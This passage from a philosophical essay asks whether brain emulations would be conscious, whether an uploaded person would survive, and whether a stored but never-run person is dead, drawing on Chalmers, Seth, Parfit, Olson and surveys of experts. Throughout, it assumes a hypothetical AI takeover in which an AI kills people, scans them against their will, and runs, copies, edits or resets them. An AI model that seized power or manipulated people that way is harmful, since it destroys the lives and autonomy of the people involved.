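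Other critics doubt that chips could replace neurons. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, cites the philosopher Rosa Cao's example of nitric oxide, a gas that neurons use as a signal and that passes through cell membranes. A replacement chip would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Chalmers can reply that he is only describing what would follow if a perfect replacement existed. That reply saves his argument, but the argument then doesn't show that an emulation without nitric oxide would be conscious. An AI with a great deal of computing power could include nitric oxide in the emulation.

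### One clerk with a very large notebook

Chips that replace neurons one for one are still billions of separate objects acting on each other. In an emulation on an ordinary computer, each processor instead updates many modelled neurons in turn and keeps the results in memory.

Chalmers extends his argument by imagining that each neuron is replaced with a tiny person who does its job. The tiny people then take over more neurons each, keeping written notes on every neuron's state, until a single clerk does all the work with a huge stack of paper. The functional organisation stays the same at every stage, so he concludes that the system of clerk and paper has the original experiences, although the clerk doesn't.

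Many people will find this harder to accept than the chips. Searle also pointed out that a simulation of something usually isn't the thing itself. A simulated storm, for example, doesn't make anyone wet. One reply is that the rain would feel wet to people inside the simulation, but as Seth points out, this assumes that those people feel anything.

A better reply, from a commenter on the online post *contra anil seth on ai consciousness*, is that a simulated calculator really does add. Some things, like rain, depend on a particular material, while others, like addition, consist entirely of computation. Seth accepts this distinction. The storm example therefore shows that simulating a brain might not be enough for consciousness, but it doesn't show whether consciousness is like rain or like addition.

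### Why the wiring of the computer might matter

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives a specific reason to think that simulating consciousness would not produce it, just as simulating rain does not produce rain. *Consciousness* (Tononi and Koch, 2014) identifies consciousness with a physical system's power to affect its own past and possible future states as a whole. To measure this power, one finds the way of cutting the system in two that makes the least difference, then calculates how much of the system's structure of causes and effects the cut destroys. The result is called Φ (phi). If the cut destroys nothing, Φ is zero and the system is just a collection of parts. According to the theory, consciousness exists only where Φ reaches a maximum, so two people in conversation do not form a third, combined mind.

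Under integrated information theory, whether an emulation is conscious depends on the physical computer, not the program. Because each transistor directly affects only a few others, Tononi and Koch suspect that a digital computer would break down into a vast number of tiny units with very low Φ, even while running a perfect model of a human brain. They compare this to simulating a giant star, which doesn't bend space around the computer. In the extreme case of a computer with a single moving head that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, they say all the causal power would be in the head. The head is much like Chalmers's clerk, but Tononi and Koch draw the opposite conclusion from his.

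They also note that any network with feedback loops has a usually much larger equivalent in which signals only go forward. For a limited time, both networks give the same outputs for the same inputs, but the feed-forward one has a Φ of zero. So under the theory, an emulation's behaviour can't reveal whether it is conscious. Supporters of the theory presumably have to accept as possible a case that Chalmers finds absurd, in which someone's brain is moved bit by bit onto an ordinary processor and their experience shrinks while they cheerfully report that nothing has changed.

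Integrated information theory has some experimental support. Researchers sent a magnetic pulse into people's brains and recorded the electrical response. The response was widespread and complex in people who were awake, and became simpler or more local in deep sleep and under general anaesthesia. But the experiments tested only living brains, and a functionalist would also expect a sleeping brain to process the pulse differently from a waking one, so the results provide little evidence about whether silicon hardware could be conscious. The theory also implies that a light sensor attached to a single bit of memory has a tiny amount of experience, which Tononi and Koch admit strongly violates intuition.

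### Does a mind have to be alive?

Seth defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He argues partly that brains have no clear division between software and hardware. Some nerve impulses, for example, seem to protect the neuron from a build-up of harmful chemicals. A model that treated those impulses purely as messages would miss part of what they do.

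The rest of Seth's argument is about what experience is for. He thinks the brain constantly predicts the signals it receives, including those from the heart and other organs, mainly to keep the body alive. In his view, emotions feel good or bad because they reflect how well it is succeeding. Even single cells work to preserve themselves by continually rebuilding their own parts. Computers don't rebuild themselves, and adding a simulated metabolism to an emulation would help make it conscious only if computation were enough for consciousness.

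Several researchers have written replies to Seth:

- Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological view but thinks that basing it on prediction is probably a wrong turn.
- Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things.
- *Diverse Intelligence* points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material as a reason to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what a conscious system is made of.

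In the essay *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel complains that it isn't always clear which property animals have and computers lack, or why it matters. Kleiner's point probably matters most for stored humans. If consciousness needs electrical fields or very precise timing, and these aren't unique to life, an AI could build hardware that has them. Seth himself says he hasn't disproved computational functionalism, and he leaves room for conscious machines that are "in some relevant sense alive".

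### Better than a chatbot, but no better as a witness

A chatbot learns from human writing, much of it about feelings, so it would probably talk about feelings whether or not it had any. An emulation would talk about them because it reproduces the processes that make a living person do so.

This gives the emulation a second advantage. To judge whether a chatbot is conscious, a functionalist has to know which features of the brain produce consciousness and then look for them in the chatbot. Nobody needs to identify those features in a sufficiently detailed emulation, because it includes them all. Both advantages largely disappear if Tononi or Seth is right, since the chatbot and the emulation could run on the same chips.

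An emulation's own word wouldn't settle the matter. Let *c* be the probability someone gives to an accurate emulation being conscious before it has spoken. Let *r*₁ be the chance that it reports having experiences if it is conscious, and *r*₂ the chance that it reports them if it isn't. After hearing the report, the probability should be

*c r*₁ ÷ (*c r*₁ + (1 − *c*) *r*₂).

What an emulation says depends on how its modelled neurons fire, and in an accurate emulation they fire the same way in both cases. So *r*₁ equals *r*₂, and the formula reduces to *c*. Someone who started at 70% should stay at 70% even after a billion revived people have said that they are conscious. Chalmers makes the same point about his switch, writing that he doesn't need to try it because he already knows that he would report no change.

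An emulation's reports about its experience would still help its builders find faults. If it said that everything had gone dark, they would know they had modelled something wrongly.

### What experts think

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people in February and March 2025 how likely it was that various kinds of computer system could, in principle, have subjective experience. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, and seven professional forecasters.

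| Type of system | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulations | 88% | 81.3% |
| Other designs, such as brain-like or quantum hardware | 85% | 76.4% |
| Machine learning systems, such as chatbots | 70% | 64.7% |

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who already took digital minds seriously. The general public is much more doubtful. In PRISM's interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Caviola said that only about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible even in principle.

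Philosophers are divided too. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, functionalism about consciousness was the most popular view among philosophers of mind, but only 36% accepted or leaned towards it. This is consistent with the 88%, because someone can expect a good emulation to be conscious without thinking that consciousness is nothing more than functional organisation. Chalmers, for example, argues only that a law of nature links the two.

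The 88% is also only the probability that *some* brain simulation *could* be conscious. The probability that a particular emulation is conscious, on whatever computer the AI uses, is the one that matters after a takeover, and it should be lower.

### What the AI runs, and what it runs it on

Neuromorphic hardware is the main alternative to a conventional computer. Its physical components behave somewhat like neurons, and in some designs they communicate in spikes. Tononi and Koch see no reason why a neuromorphic model of the brain couldn't one day approach human consciousness. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), which takes the same point of view, accepts that a silicon brain with the right causal structure would be conscious in the same sense as a human one. But a chip that saved space by using one circuit to model thousands of neurons would lose much of this advantage over a conventional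 computer.

The table shows roughly what each view implies.

| What the AI runs | Functionalism | Integrated information theory | Biological naturalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot imitating someone, on a conventional computer | Unclear | Almost no consciousness | Not conscious |
| A coarse brain model, on a conventional computer | Depends on what it leaves out | Almost no consciousness | Not conscious |
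| A detailed emulation, on a conventional computer | Conscious | Almost no consciousness | Not conscious |
| A detailed emulation, on neuromorphic hardware | Conscious | Possibly as conscious as a person | Only if the hardware is in some sense alive |
| A living brain regrown from the record | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious |

Suppose, as an invented example, that someone gives functionalism a probability of 60% and the other two views 20% each. A detailed emulation on a conventional computer would then have about a 60% chance of being conscious, one on suitable neuromorphic hardware about 80%, and a regrown brain close to 100%. Better hardware can't raise the chance for a coarse model in the same way, because the model may lack the organisation that all three views require.

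An AI might also run simulated people at a thousandth of normal speed to save power. Chalmers admits that his switch can't directly test whether this would change what their experience is like, because a slow circuit wouldn't work inside a fast brain, but he thinks it would be odd if speed alone made a difference.

An AI that cared about the people it had recorded would have a reason to pay for the better hardware. An AI that simulated them to study their behaviour, or to hear them approve of its work, would get the same results from the cheapest computer that gave the right outputs. It could also leave out any part of the brain model that didn't affect those outputs, without finding out whether the simulated people's experience depended on that part.

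## Would a person who is scanned and simulated have survived?

Suppose a woman named Ruth dies in a takeover. A robot preserves her brain within minutes, a machine slices and images it, and an AI stores the record. Years later, the AI uses the record to run an accurate emulation of her brain, which we will assume is conscious. Someone wakes up in a simulated bedroom, remembers the robot, and asks where her children are.

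She is certain that she is Ruth, but she would be just as certain if Ruth had died for good and the AI had made a new person with Ruth's memories. A better scan wouldn't show whether she is right.

### Exactly alike, or one and the same

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) distinguishes qualitative identity, which is exact similarity, from numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing. He uses the example of two white billiard balls, which can be exactly alike but are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it looks different but is still the same ball. When friends say that a man "isn't the same person" since his accident, they mean that he has changed, not that he has died and been replaced by someone else.

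An accurate emulation is similar to Ruth in every way that affects her mind, but that doesn't make it Ruth. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If someone kills Chalmers, he is dead, though the twin's survival may be some consolation. So the right organisation could be enough for consciousness, as he believes, without being enough for identity.

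Unlike the twin, whose memories match those of Chalmers without coming from him, Ruth's emulation remembers her wedding because Ruth was there. Theories of personal identity differ on whether this causal link is enough for Ruth to have survived.

### The psychological view

Parfit's best-known example is a traveller who steps into a booth on Earth and presses a button. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the state of every cell. The information takes three minutes to reach Mars by radio, and a machine there uses it to build a body out of new matter. The man who steps out remembers pressing the button and still has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some people think the traveller has got to Mars very quickly, while others think he is dead and a replica has taken his place.

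On the psychological view, he has got to Mars. John Locke proposed an early version of this view in the 1690s, based on memory, but memory alone leads to a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* gives the example of an old woman who remembers being a lawyer but has forgotten being a student, although the lawyer remembered it. If memory makes people identical, the old woman is the lawyer and the lawyer is the student, but the old woman isn't the student.

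Parfit avoids this by using chains. A person at one time and a person at another are psychologically *connected* if there are direct links between them, such as a memory of an experience, an intention later carried out, or a lasting belief. The connection is strong if there are at least half as many links as there are over a day in nearly any actual person's life. Psychological *continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connections, so the old woman is continuous with the student even though few direct links remain.

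Parfit adds that the continuity must have the right kind of cause, and he describes three versions of the view. On the narrow version, only the normal cause counts, which includes the survival of the brain, so Ruth's emulation isn't Ruth. On the wide version any reliable cause counts, and on the widest any cause does, so on both of these the emulation is Ruth. Parfit doesn't think the choice between them matters much. If artificial eyes gave a blind woman accurate visual experiences, people could argue about whether she was really "seeing", but what she had would be just as good as ordinary sight.

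The cause could matter more if the scan was poor. Parfit describes a climber who is knocked unconscious and later learns from a companion what the companion shouted just before the fall. Years later he seems to remember the shout. His impression is accurate, but it isn't a memory, because it comes from the companion's account. If an AI used Ruth's letters to fill a gap in her record, the emulation would have impressions like this. The widest version might count them, because they would trace back to Ruth's experiences. If the AI instead filled the gap with whatever is typical of human beings, no version would count the resulting impressions, even where the guess was right.

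### Does it have to be the same brain?

Most people who study philosophy in the West are drawn to the psychological view when they think about brain transplants. If a surgeon put Ruth's brain into another body, the patient would wake up with Ruth's memories, and it is natural to say that Ruth had a new body. A scan differs from a transplant because it transfers only information, not the brain itself.

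Philosophers who hold some form of the psychological view disagree about whether that is enough. Sydney Shoemaker thought a person could move from one brain to another if a machine copied all their mental contents across. Peter Unger disagrees because he thinks something physical has to keep the mind's basic capacities going throughout. Jeff McMahan has defended the idea that we are something like brains. If he is right, Ruth would not survive the destruction of her brain, however good the record is.

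In *From Carbon to Silicon*, a student thesis at Caltech, Taveira (2025) imagines that a car crash has left you with hours to live and your doctors offer two operations. One scans your brain and uploads your mind to a supercomputer, which then controls a new body that has no brain. The other is a dangerous transplant of your own brain into a similar body. Someone who thinks survival requires the same brain should take the transplant at almost any risk, since on that view the scan offers no chance of survival. Taveira argues that uploading is a way to survive.

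The philosopher Eric Olson (not the Olson who wrote about expanding civilisations) gives a general argument against uploading in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*. He says that people are material things, and that you can't send a material thing anywhere just by sending information about it, any more than you can send a dog by telegraph. A dog can replace all its matter bit by bit, as living bodies do, but not all at once. When Ruth's brain is scanned, no matter passes from it into the computer, so Olson concludes that Ruth doesn't either.

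Parfit would ask why the brain should matter more than the liver, since nobody thinks a patient dies when a surgeon replaces her liver with one that works equally well. The obvious answer is that the brain carries her memories and character, but then an exact duplicate that carries them should do just as well. This is a good argument against people who value the brain for what it does, but it is less effective against those who think a person *is* her brain, since on their view the duplicate is another person.

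Because of this disagreement, it matters somewhat how the AI stores people. Parfit mentions a gold watch that spent a month in pieces on a repairer's shelf, and most people would say that the owner got the same watch back. By the same reasoning, Ruth might have survived if the AI kept her actual brain and eventually repaired it. Chalmers compares such a case to waking from a long coma. Once the AI slices her brain to scan it, she can come back only on the views that accept copies.

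### The biological view

Olson himself thinks that we are animals. On this biological view, Ruth is a living organism that began as an embryo, long before it had any memories. She lasts as long as that organism does. Olson points out that no computer was ever an embryo of a few dozen cells. Copying Ruth's mind into a computer doesn't move the organism there, whether it is alive or dead, so on this view the simulation isn't Ruth.

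His main argument for this is the "too many thinkers" problem:

1. There is a human animal in your chair, the same size and shape as you.
2. Healthy adult human animals can apparently think. This one has a working brain and behaves intelligently.
3. On the psychological view you can't be that animal. You would go with your brain if surgeons transplanted it, while the animal would stay behind with an empty head.
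4. So there are two thinkers in the chair, with exactly the same thoughts.
5. You couldn't know which of them you were, because any reason you had for believing that you weren't the animal would be available to the animal too.

It is simpler to suppose that there is one thinker, and that you are the animal.

Defenders of the psychological view have several replies. Shoemaker denied that human animals think, although this seems to imply that no animal does. Harold Noonan says that the word "I" refers only to persons, so when the animal says "I", it is talking about you and makes no mistake. Others, called "new animalists", say that the animal would go with the transplanted brain, because the surgeon would cut it down to a very small animal and then give it new parts.

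Each of these replies has a drawback, but so does the biological view. It implies that a woman whose brain is moved into another body stays behind as the patient without a brain, which most animalists admit is hard to believe. Paul Snowdon tried to make it easier to believe with the case of a patient whose brain tumour will kill her unless she gets a donated brain. She would lose all her memories, but the operation might still save her life.

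On the biological view, the emulation isn't Ruth because it isn't an organism. A living human body built from the record wouldn't be her either, since it would be a new organism. The view also implies that a man would survive if an AI kept him alive in a shelter but completely rewrote his memories and character.

### Souls, and other extra facts

Plato and Descartes thought that each of us is, or has, an immaterial soul. A brain scan wouldn't record it. Ruth's soul might attach itself to the emulation, or the emulation might have a new soul or none. We are assuming that the emulation is conscious, so it must have a soul if consciousness requires one, but no test could show whether that soul was Ruth's or a new one.

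Some religious beliefs about survival count against uploading. Parfit mentions Christians who insist on burial because they think that if a body is burned and its ashes scattered, even God could make only a replica. Others believe that God could resurrect someone by reassembling the original matter. Both views require physical continuity, which Ruth's emulation lacks.

Some philosophers reject souls but still think that identity is a further fact, beyond any physical or psychological continuity. Others, such as Trenton Merricks, think that continuity is good evidence of survival but doesn't guarantee it. None of these positions settles whether Ruth has survived.

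Parfit argues against any such extra fact by imagining a series of operations. In each one, surgeons replace a few more of his cells and change his psychology slightly more, until the last patient has nothing in common with him. If there is always a definite answer to whether the patient is Parfit, then somewhere in the series a few cells and one small psychological change determine whether he survives, which he finds incredible. He thinks the question is empty in the middle of the series, as it can be when a political party splits and people ask which half is the original. In his view, once we know how the patient's body and mind are related to his own, there is nothing more to know.

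### Are you a pattern?

Some supporters of uploading say that a person is a pattern of information. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks, which stays while the water changes. A pattern can have many instances, just as *Moby-Dick* has many copies and burning one of them doesn't destroy the novel. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract objects of this kind, in which case one person could also have many instances. He concludes that uploading is incompatible with the leading theories of identity, which treat a mind as one particular thing, and that Chalmers's defence of uploading is therefore unsound.

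On the pattern view, running the record brings Ruth back if it captured the right pattern. Olson considers this view impossible to take seriously, because patterns don't do anything or change. When someone moves the chairs in a room from a square into a circle, the chairs take on a different pattern, but the square itself doesn't become circular. Ruth changes when she falls asleep or learns something, so she can at most be an *instance* of a pattern. Every physical object is an instance of a pattern, and this doesn't explain how one instance could be the same person as another.

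He also offers a puzzle in which two societies each have a scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain, made shortly before his death. The Austrian society wants to bring Wittgenstein back to attract visitors. The British society thinks he has suffered enough for philosophy, so it wants only a replica to answer its many questions about his work. Yet both societies would apparently do the same thing, which is to load the same data into the same kind of computer. On the pattern view, bringing Wittgenstein back is no different from making a perfect replica, because the replica *is* Wittgenstein. Anyone who thinks a person differs from a copy has to explain what the difference is.

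An AI might face the same puzzle. It would follow the same steps whether it wanted to save Ruth or to study her without bringing her back.

### When the AI runs Ruth twice

Files are easy to copy, so suppose the AI runs Ruth's record on two computers at once. Call the results Ruth A and Ruth B. Each inherits her memories from Ruth in exactly the same way, so it seems that if either is Ruth, both are. But numerical identity is transitive:

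if A = Ruth and Ruth = B, then A = B.

A and B are not the same person, since within a minute A might be crying while B is trying to open a window. So at least one of them isn't Ruth, and nothing could make one of them Ruth but not the other. Olson goes further and argues that the AI does the same thing to the data whether it runs one copy or two, so if two runs don't bring Ruth back, it is hard to see how one could.

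The usual reply is to add a rule against branching, under which Ruth survives only if she has a single successor. Under Robert Nozick's more flexible closest continuer theory, Ruth is whichever later being continues her most closely, provided that it is close enough and no other being is equally close. If her body had survived the scan, the woman in that body would be Ruth and the emulation would be a copy. With the body gone, a single emulation would be Ruth, but if there were two equally good emulations, neither would be Ruth.

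This makes Ruth's survival depend on events that have nothing to do with her. If aliens bought a copy of the archive and ran it at the same moment as the AI, Ruth would be dead, but if their computer failed to start, she would be alive, even though nothing in the AI's own computer would differ. Olson similarly worries that if branching ends a person, Martians could end him in the middle of a sentence by secretly scanning his brain and running a copy, and nobody would notice. Nozick's theory avoids that result by favouring the original body, but Olson asks why bodily continuity should count here when it isn't needed for ordinary uploading.

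David Lewis argued instead that there were two people all along. Before the scan they shared one body and had the same thoughts, like two roads that run together before they fork. Lewis thought of a person as spread out in time, with a part for each period of their life, so two people can share their early parts. This removes the contradiction, but it has the strange result that the number of people in Ruth's body before the scan depends on what happens afterward. If an AI ran her record a million times centuries later, a million people would have shared her body on the morning of the takeover.

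Supporters of "branching identity" say that Ruth continues as both A and B. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, an essay on the Carboncopies Foundation's website, defends this view for cases where the original person is awake during the scan and survives it. The essay argues that the stream of consciousness divides and that neither branch is merely a copy, whereas many people assume that the stream stays with the original body and the upload starts a new one. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* rejects Lewis's account and reaches a similar conclusion by treating the person as a type and the branches as tokens, much as two printed copies are the same novel.

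But A and B still aren't the same person, so "continues as" can't mean numerical identity. If it means some looser relation, such as being continuous with Ruth's stream of consciousness, then branching identity is consistent and fairly close to Parfit's position.

Parfit thinks the best description is that Ruth is neither A nor B, and that this is nothing like death. Her relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. It isn't identity only because there are two of them, and "two does not equal zero". Psychological connectedness and continuity, which he calls Relation R, are what it makes sense to care about, and he thinks it hardly matters whether a living brain or a machine causes them.

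Parfit argues that ordinary survival never contained the deep extra fact that we imagine, so it is little better than being destroyed and having a replica. He doesn't claim that being copied is as good as ordinary survival used to seem, which matters for anyone who finds his view comforting. Parfit himself found it liberating, and it made him care less about his own death. But he admitted that he might still be afraid to press the green button, just as he might be afraid at a skyscraper window while knowing he was safe.

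Olson tests Parfit's claim by imagining that criminals have kidnapped you. They are going to scan your brain without harming it and run the result. They will then torture either you or the emulation, and let you choose which. If the emulation had everything that matters in survival, a completely selfish person wouldn't mind which they chose. Olson would much rather they tortured the emulation, and suspects that most people would agree. But he isn't very confident, since he could be wrong about what is in his own interest.

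His example, unlike Ruth's case, includes a living human. Suppose instead that a robot is about to kill you, and that the AI will then run your record in either a pleasant simulation or a horrible one. Many people would probably fear the horrible one for their own sake, and not only feel sorry for whoever woke up in it. That reaction supports Parfit. But Olson could reply that these people are picturing themselves waking up, and so already assume that the simulated person would be them.

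### Chalmers on three ways to upload

Chalmers divides uploading into several kinds, and his verdict depends on the kind. Ruth's case is destructive uploading with a delay. Chalmers gives one argument that it is death and another that it is survival.

The pessimistic argument starts with a scan that leaves Dave's body unharmed. The original, BioDave, walks away, and the simulation, DigiDave, wakes up in a computer. It seems that BioDave is Dave and that DigiDave has no claim to Dave's house or friends. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, there seems to be no reason why destroying BioDave would turn DigiDave into Dave.

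Chalmers makes the optimistic argument by returning to the idea of replacing a brain with chips. A surgeon replaces 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. Replacing 1% surely doesn't kill him, so the patient is still Dave after one month, after two, and so on up to 100. If the surgeon did it over a few hours, with Dave awake the whole time, there would be one unbroken stream of consciousness. Doing it in minutes or seconds doesn't seem different in principle. The limiting case is replacing the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading.

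The two arguments can't both be right. Chalmers thinks the optimist should answer the first by treating harmless scanning as a case of branching, in which Dave survives as both the original and the copy. He thinks the pessimist should answer the second by saying that the intermediate stages are essential. A ship remains the same ship if workers replace its planks one by one, but an identical ship built from scratch is a new one. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before having his own brain destroyed. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, which he considers the safest kind.

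Gradual uploading requires a living patient. In the method Chalmers describes, tiny devices attach to neurons, learn to imitate them and then replace them. An AI that killed everyone first couldn't use this method. An AI that had secured its power and cared about people could offer it to anyone still alive, and gradual uploading would have a better chance of preserving them than any scan of their brains after death.

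Chalmers also considers reconstructive uploading, in which an AI rebuilds someone from whatever records exist, such as medical scans, DNA, videos, writings and the testimony of friends. He says that if it produced a good enough working copy of Einstein, people should regard it as they would any other upload. An optimist would say that Einstein had woken from a long coma, while a pessimist would say that this was at best a copy. Chalmers hopes that a superintelligence could infer a great deal about the person from general knowledge of human brains. Without a record of the person's brain, though, it could probably produce only an imitation, and the question of identity wouldn't arise.

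### What philosophers say when asked

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked English-speaking philosophers about uploading and the teletransporter. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give these shares of respondents who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

| Question | Survival | Death | Other | Number answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital emulation replaces the brain | 27% | 54% | 19% | 1,016 |
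| Teletransporter with new matter | 35% | 40% | 26% | 1,575 |

So philosophers who chose a side thought by about two to one that uploading is death. They might not answer the same way about Ruth, because the survey didn't tell them to assume that the emulation was conscious, and some of the 54% may have said "death" because they thought it wouldn't be. The teletransporter avoids this problem because it produces a living human being, and philosophers are much more evenly divided about it. Their answers to that case may therefore be a better guide to what they would say about Ruth, although someone who thinks that a person must be a living thing could believe that people survive teletransportation but not emulation.

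The psychological view was the most popular theory of identity in the survey, at 44%, followed by the biological view at 19% and the further-fact view at 15%. Someone can accept the psychological view without believing that they would survive as a copy. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 version of the survey, 67% of the psychological view's supporters thought that the teletransporter was survival and 22% thought it was death. The 22% probably includes people who, like Unger, think survival requires the brain to continue. Among supporters of the biological view, 12% said survival and 70% said death.

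### What is different after a takeover

Philosophers usually imagine volunteers who step into a machine and wake up moments later. After a takeover, an AI might instead scan people against their will, store them for a million years, run them many times and edit them.

In none of the theories does survival depend on consent. A patient who wakes up after an operation she refused is still the same patient, and if Ruth can survive a scan, she can survive one she didn't agree to. Her lack of consent matters to how we judge what the AI did. If the psychological view is right, the AI has kidnapped her, and if the biological view is right, it has killed her and made someone else. An unwanted scan can also slightly weaken psychological continuity, because Parfit counts carrying out an earlier intention as one of its links, and Ruth can't carry out most of hers if her job, her garden and her friends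 no longer exist.

A long gap before the emulation starts makes little difference. If the record stays intact, an emulation started after a million years is as closely connected to the dying Ruth as one started the next day, and far more closely than Ruth at twenty was. On the psychological view, the gap matters only if the data decay, or if there are so many repairs and replacements that the link no longer seems reliable. People who think survival requires the same brain would care what happened to the brain in the meantime, not how long the gap was.

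Stopping and restarting an emulation complicates the question of survival further. If the AI pauses an emulation and later resumes it where it left off, the pause is like dreamless sleep. But in the repeated one-hour experiments described earlier, each run is a new branch from the same starting point, although no two branches exist at the same time.

The rule against branching has the odd result that whether a run is Ruth depends on when the other runs happen. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the rule, a later being is you only if no other being is continuous with you *at that time*. If the AI did a thousand one-hour runs one after another, each would satisfy the rule and be Ruth, who would lose an hour's memory a thousand times. If it did the same runs simultaneously on a thousand computers, none would be Ruth, although every experience in them could be exactly the same.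 One could change the rule to count successors at any time, but then whether the first run was Ruth would depend on whether the AI ever started a second. Parfit's approach seems better here because each run has the same relation to Ruth whether the runs are successive or simultaneous.

The longer a run lasts, the more is lost when it ends. Forgetting an hour is a small loss. But if the AI ran Ruth for 40 years and then reset her, someone would lose 40 years of memories, friendships and plans. The record would still exist, but it would only preserve Ruth as she was 40 years earlier, so for the woman who had lived those years, the reset would be close to an ordinary death.

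Edits matter most to the psychological view. Suppose an AI wants Ruth to enjoy its company and changes her a little at a time, so that each version keeps 90% of its links to the one before. Every step is well above Parfit's threshold, so the chain never breaks and the final version still counts as Ruth. After 20 edits, though, only about 12% of the original links are left (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). If the AI had made the same changes all at once, the chain would have broken and the result would be someone else. Chalmers also thinks people could survive a complete overhaul of their minds if it was gradual enough. Parfit considers connectedness more important than continuity, so he would presumably say that little of what matters in Ruth's survival remained in either case.

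The table shows whether the original person survives on the most natural reading of each view. The psychological column assumes that psychological continuity can have any reliable cause, and the last column shows how much of what Parfit thinks matters is preserved.

| Case | Psychological view | Same brain needed | Biological view | Soul view | Pattern view | Parfit: what matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
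| One accurate emulation, run after death | Yes | No | No | Unknown | Yes | Nearly all |
| The same, after a million years | Yes | No | No | Unknown | Yes | Nearly all |
| Two runs at once | Neither, or both on Lewis's account | No | No | Presumably one at most | Yes, two instances | Nearly all, in each |
| Emulation changed by many small edits | Yes, if the chain holds | No | No | Unknown | No, the pattern is different | Less with each edit |
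| Imitation built from texts and videos | No | No | No | Unknown | No | Very little |
| Chips gradually replace a living brain | Yes | Disputed | Only while the body lives | Unknown | Yes | Nearly all |
| AI repairs and wakes the original brain | Yes | Yes | Usually no, if only the brain is left | Unknown | Yes | Nearly all |

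## Is a person who is stored but never run dead?

The AI might never run Ruth's record. Her body is gone, but an archive holds a detailed description of her brain. Any doctor today would call her dead. Some supporters of cryonics, the practice of freezing people at death in the hope that future medicine can revive them, would disagree. They think nobody is dead until it has become impossible to bring them back.

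### From the pulse to the brain

Doctors used to pronounce people dead after several minutes without a pulse, a breath or any response. This worked because the heart, lungs and brain depend on each other, so when one failed, the others soon failed too. In the 1950s, ventilators let doctors keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee proposed counting such patients as dead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death*, the reasons included the cost of hopeless treatment and the new interest in transplants, since removing a heart from a living patient could be homicide.

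American states use laws modelled on a 1981 text, under which a person is dead after the "irreversible cessation" either of circulation and breathing or of all functions of the entire brain. Britain's criterion for brain death is the loss of brainstem function rather than of all brain functions. Different rules can give the same person two dates of death. Doctors declared Jahi McMath dead under California law in 2013, based on her brain function, and again under New Jersey law in 2018, based on her heart and lung function.

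Ruth is dead by all these standards. *Cryopreservation and current legal problems* concludes that a frozen person would be legally dead in Britain even with an intact brain and a theoretical chance of revival.

The word "irreversible" doesn't clearly fit some patients whom doctors declare dead, though. Surgeons sometimes take organs from patients whose hearts have stopped after a decision to end life support. They usually wait five minutes to make sure the heart won't restart by itself. A machine might still restore the circulation, but nobody is going to use one. Many doctors therefore prefer the word "permanent", meaning that the function won't return by itself and nobody will restore it. Critics reply that this is a rule for when doctors may declare someone dead, not an account of what makes someone dead. If two patients were in exactly the same condition five minutes after their hearts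 stopped, and a team was about to resuscitate one of them, only the other would count as dead.

Ruth's case has the same ambiguity. If death only has to be permanent, she is dead as long as the AI never runs her record, even if it could.

### Merkle's criterion

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed a stricter test, the information-theoretic criterion, in *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992). Under this criterion, a person is dead if the brain structures that hold their memories and personality are "so disrupted that it is no longer possible in principle to recover them". The person is not dead if someone could in principle work out what those structures were like and so restore the person to a working state.

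On his web page *Information-Theoretic Death*, Merkle compares a patient to a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. It stops working when it hits the concrete, but the pattern on its disk survives, and with enough effort someone could repair the computer. His example of a person who really is dead is someone who has a heart attack and is then cremated.

Merkle was mainly defending the freezing of bodies, but his test also seems to cover Ruth. The 1992 version refers to structures "in the brain", but the later wording drops that phrase. He also thinks that a digital file could fully describe a mind, much as an MP3 describes a piece of music. If Ruth's record is good enough, she isn't dead by his criterion, even though a machine has cut her brain into slices.

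Andrade and Campo Redondo (2023), in *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect*, call Merkle's criterion "somewhat fringe" because few people outside cryonics defend it, but add that it fits well with the psychological view of identity, which many philosophers accept. Their main example is Thomas Donaldson, whose doctors found a brain tumour in 1988. He asked the California courts to let doctors end his life early so that they could freeze his brain before the tumour destroyed it. Legally he was asking to die, but by Merkle's criterion he was trying to avoid death, since waiting would have let the tumour destroy him. The courts refused, and he lived until 2006.

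### What doctors think

Merkle's criterion is only useful if preserved brains still contain the information. The team that questioned neuroscientists about this has since questioned doctors. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) report answers from 334 American physicians, of whom 150 were primary care doctors and the rest specialists. The team recruited the physicians in October 2025 through Sermo, an online platform that checks its members' medical registration, and paid them $28 or $43 each.

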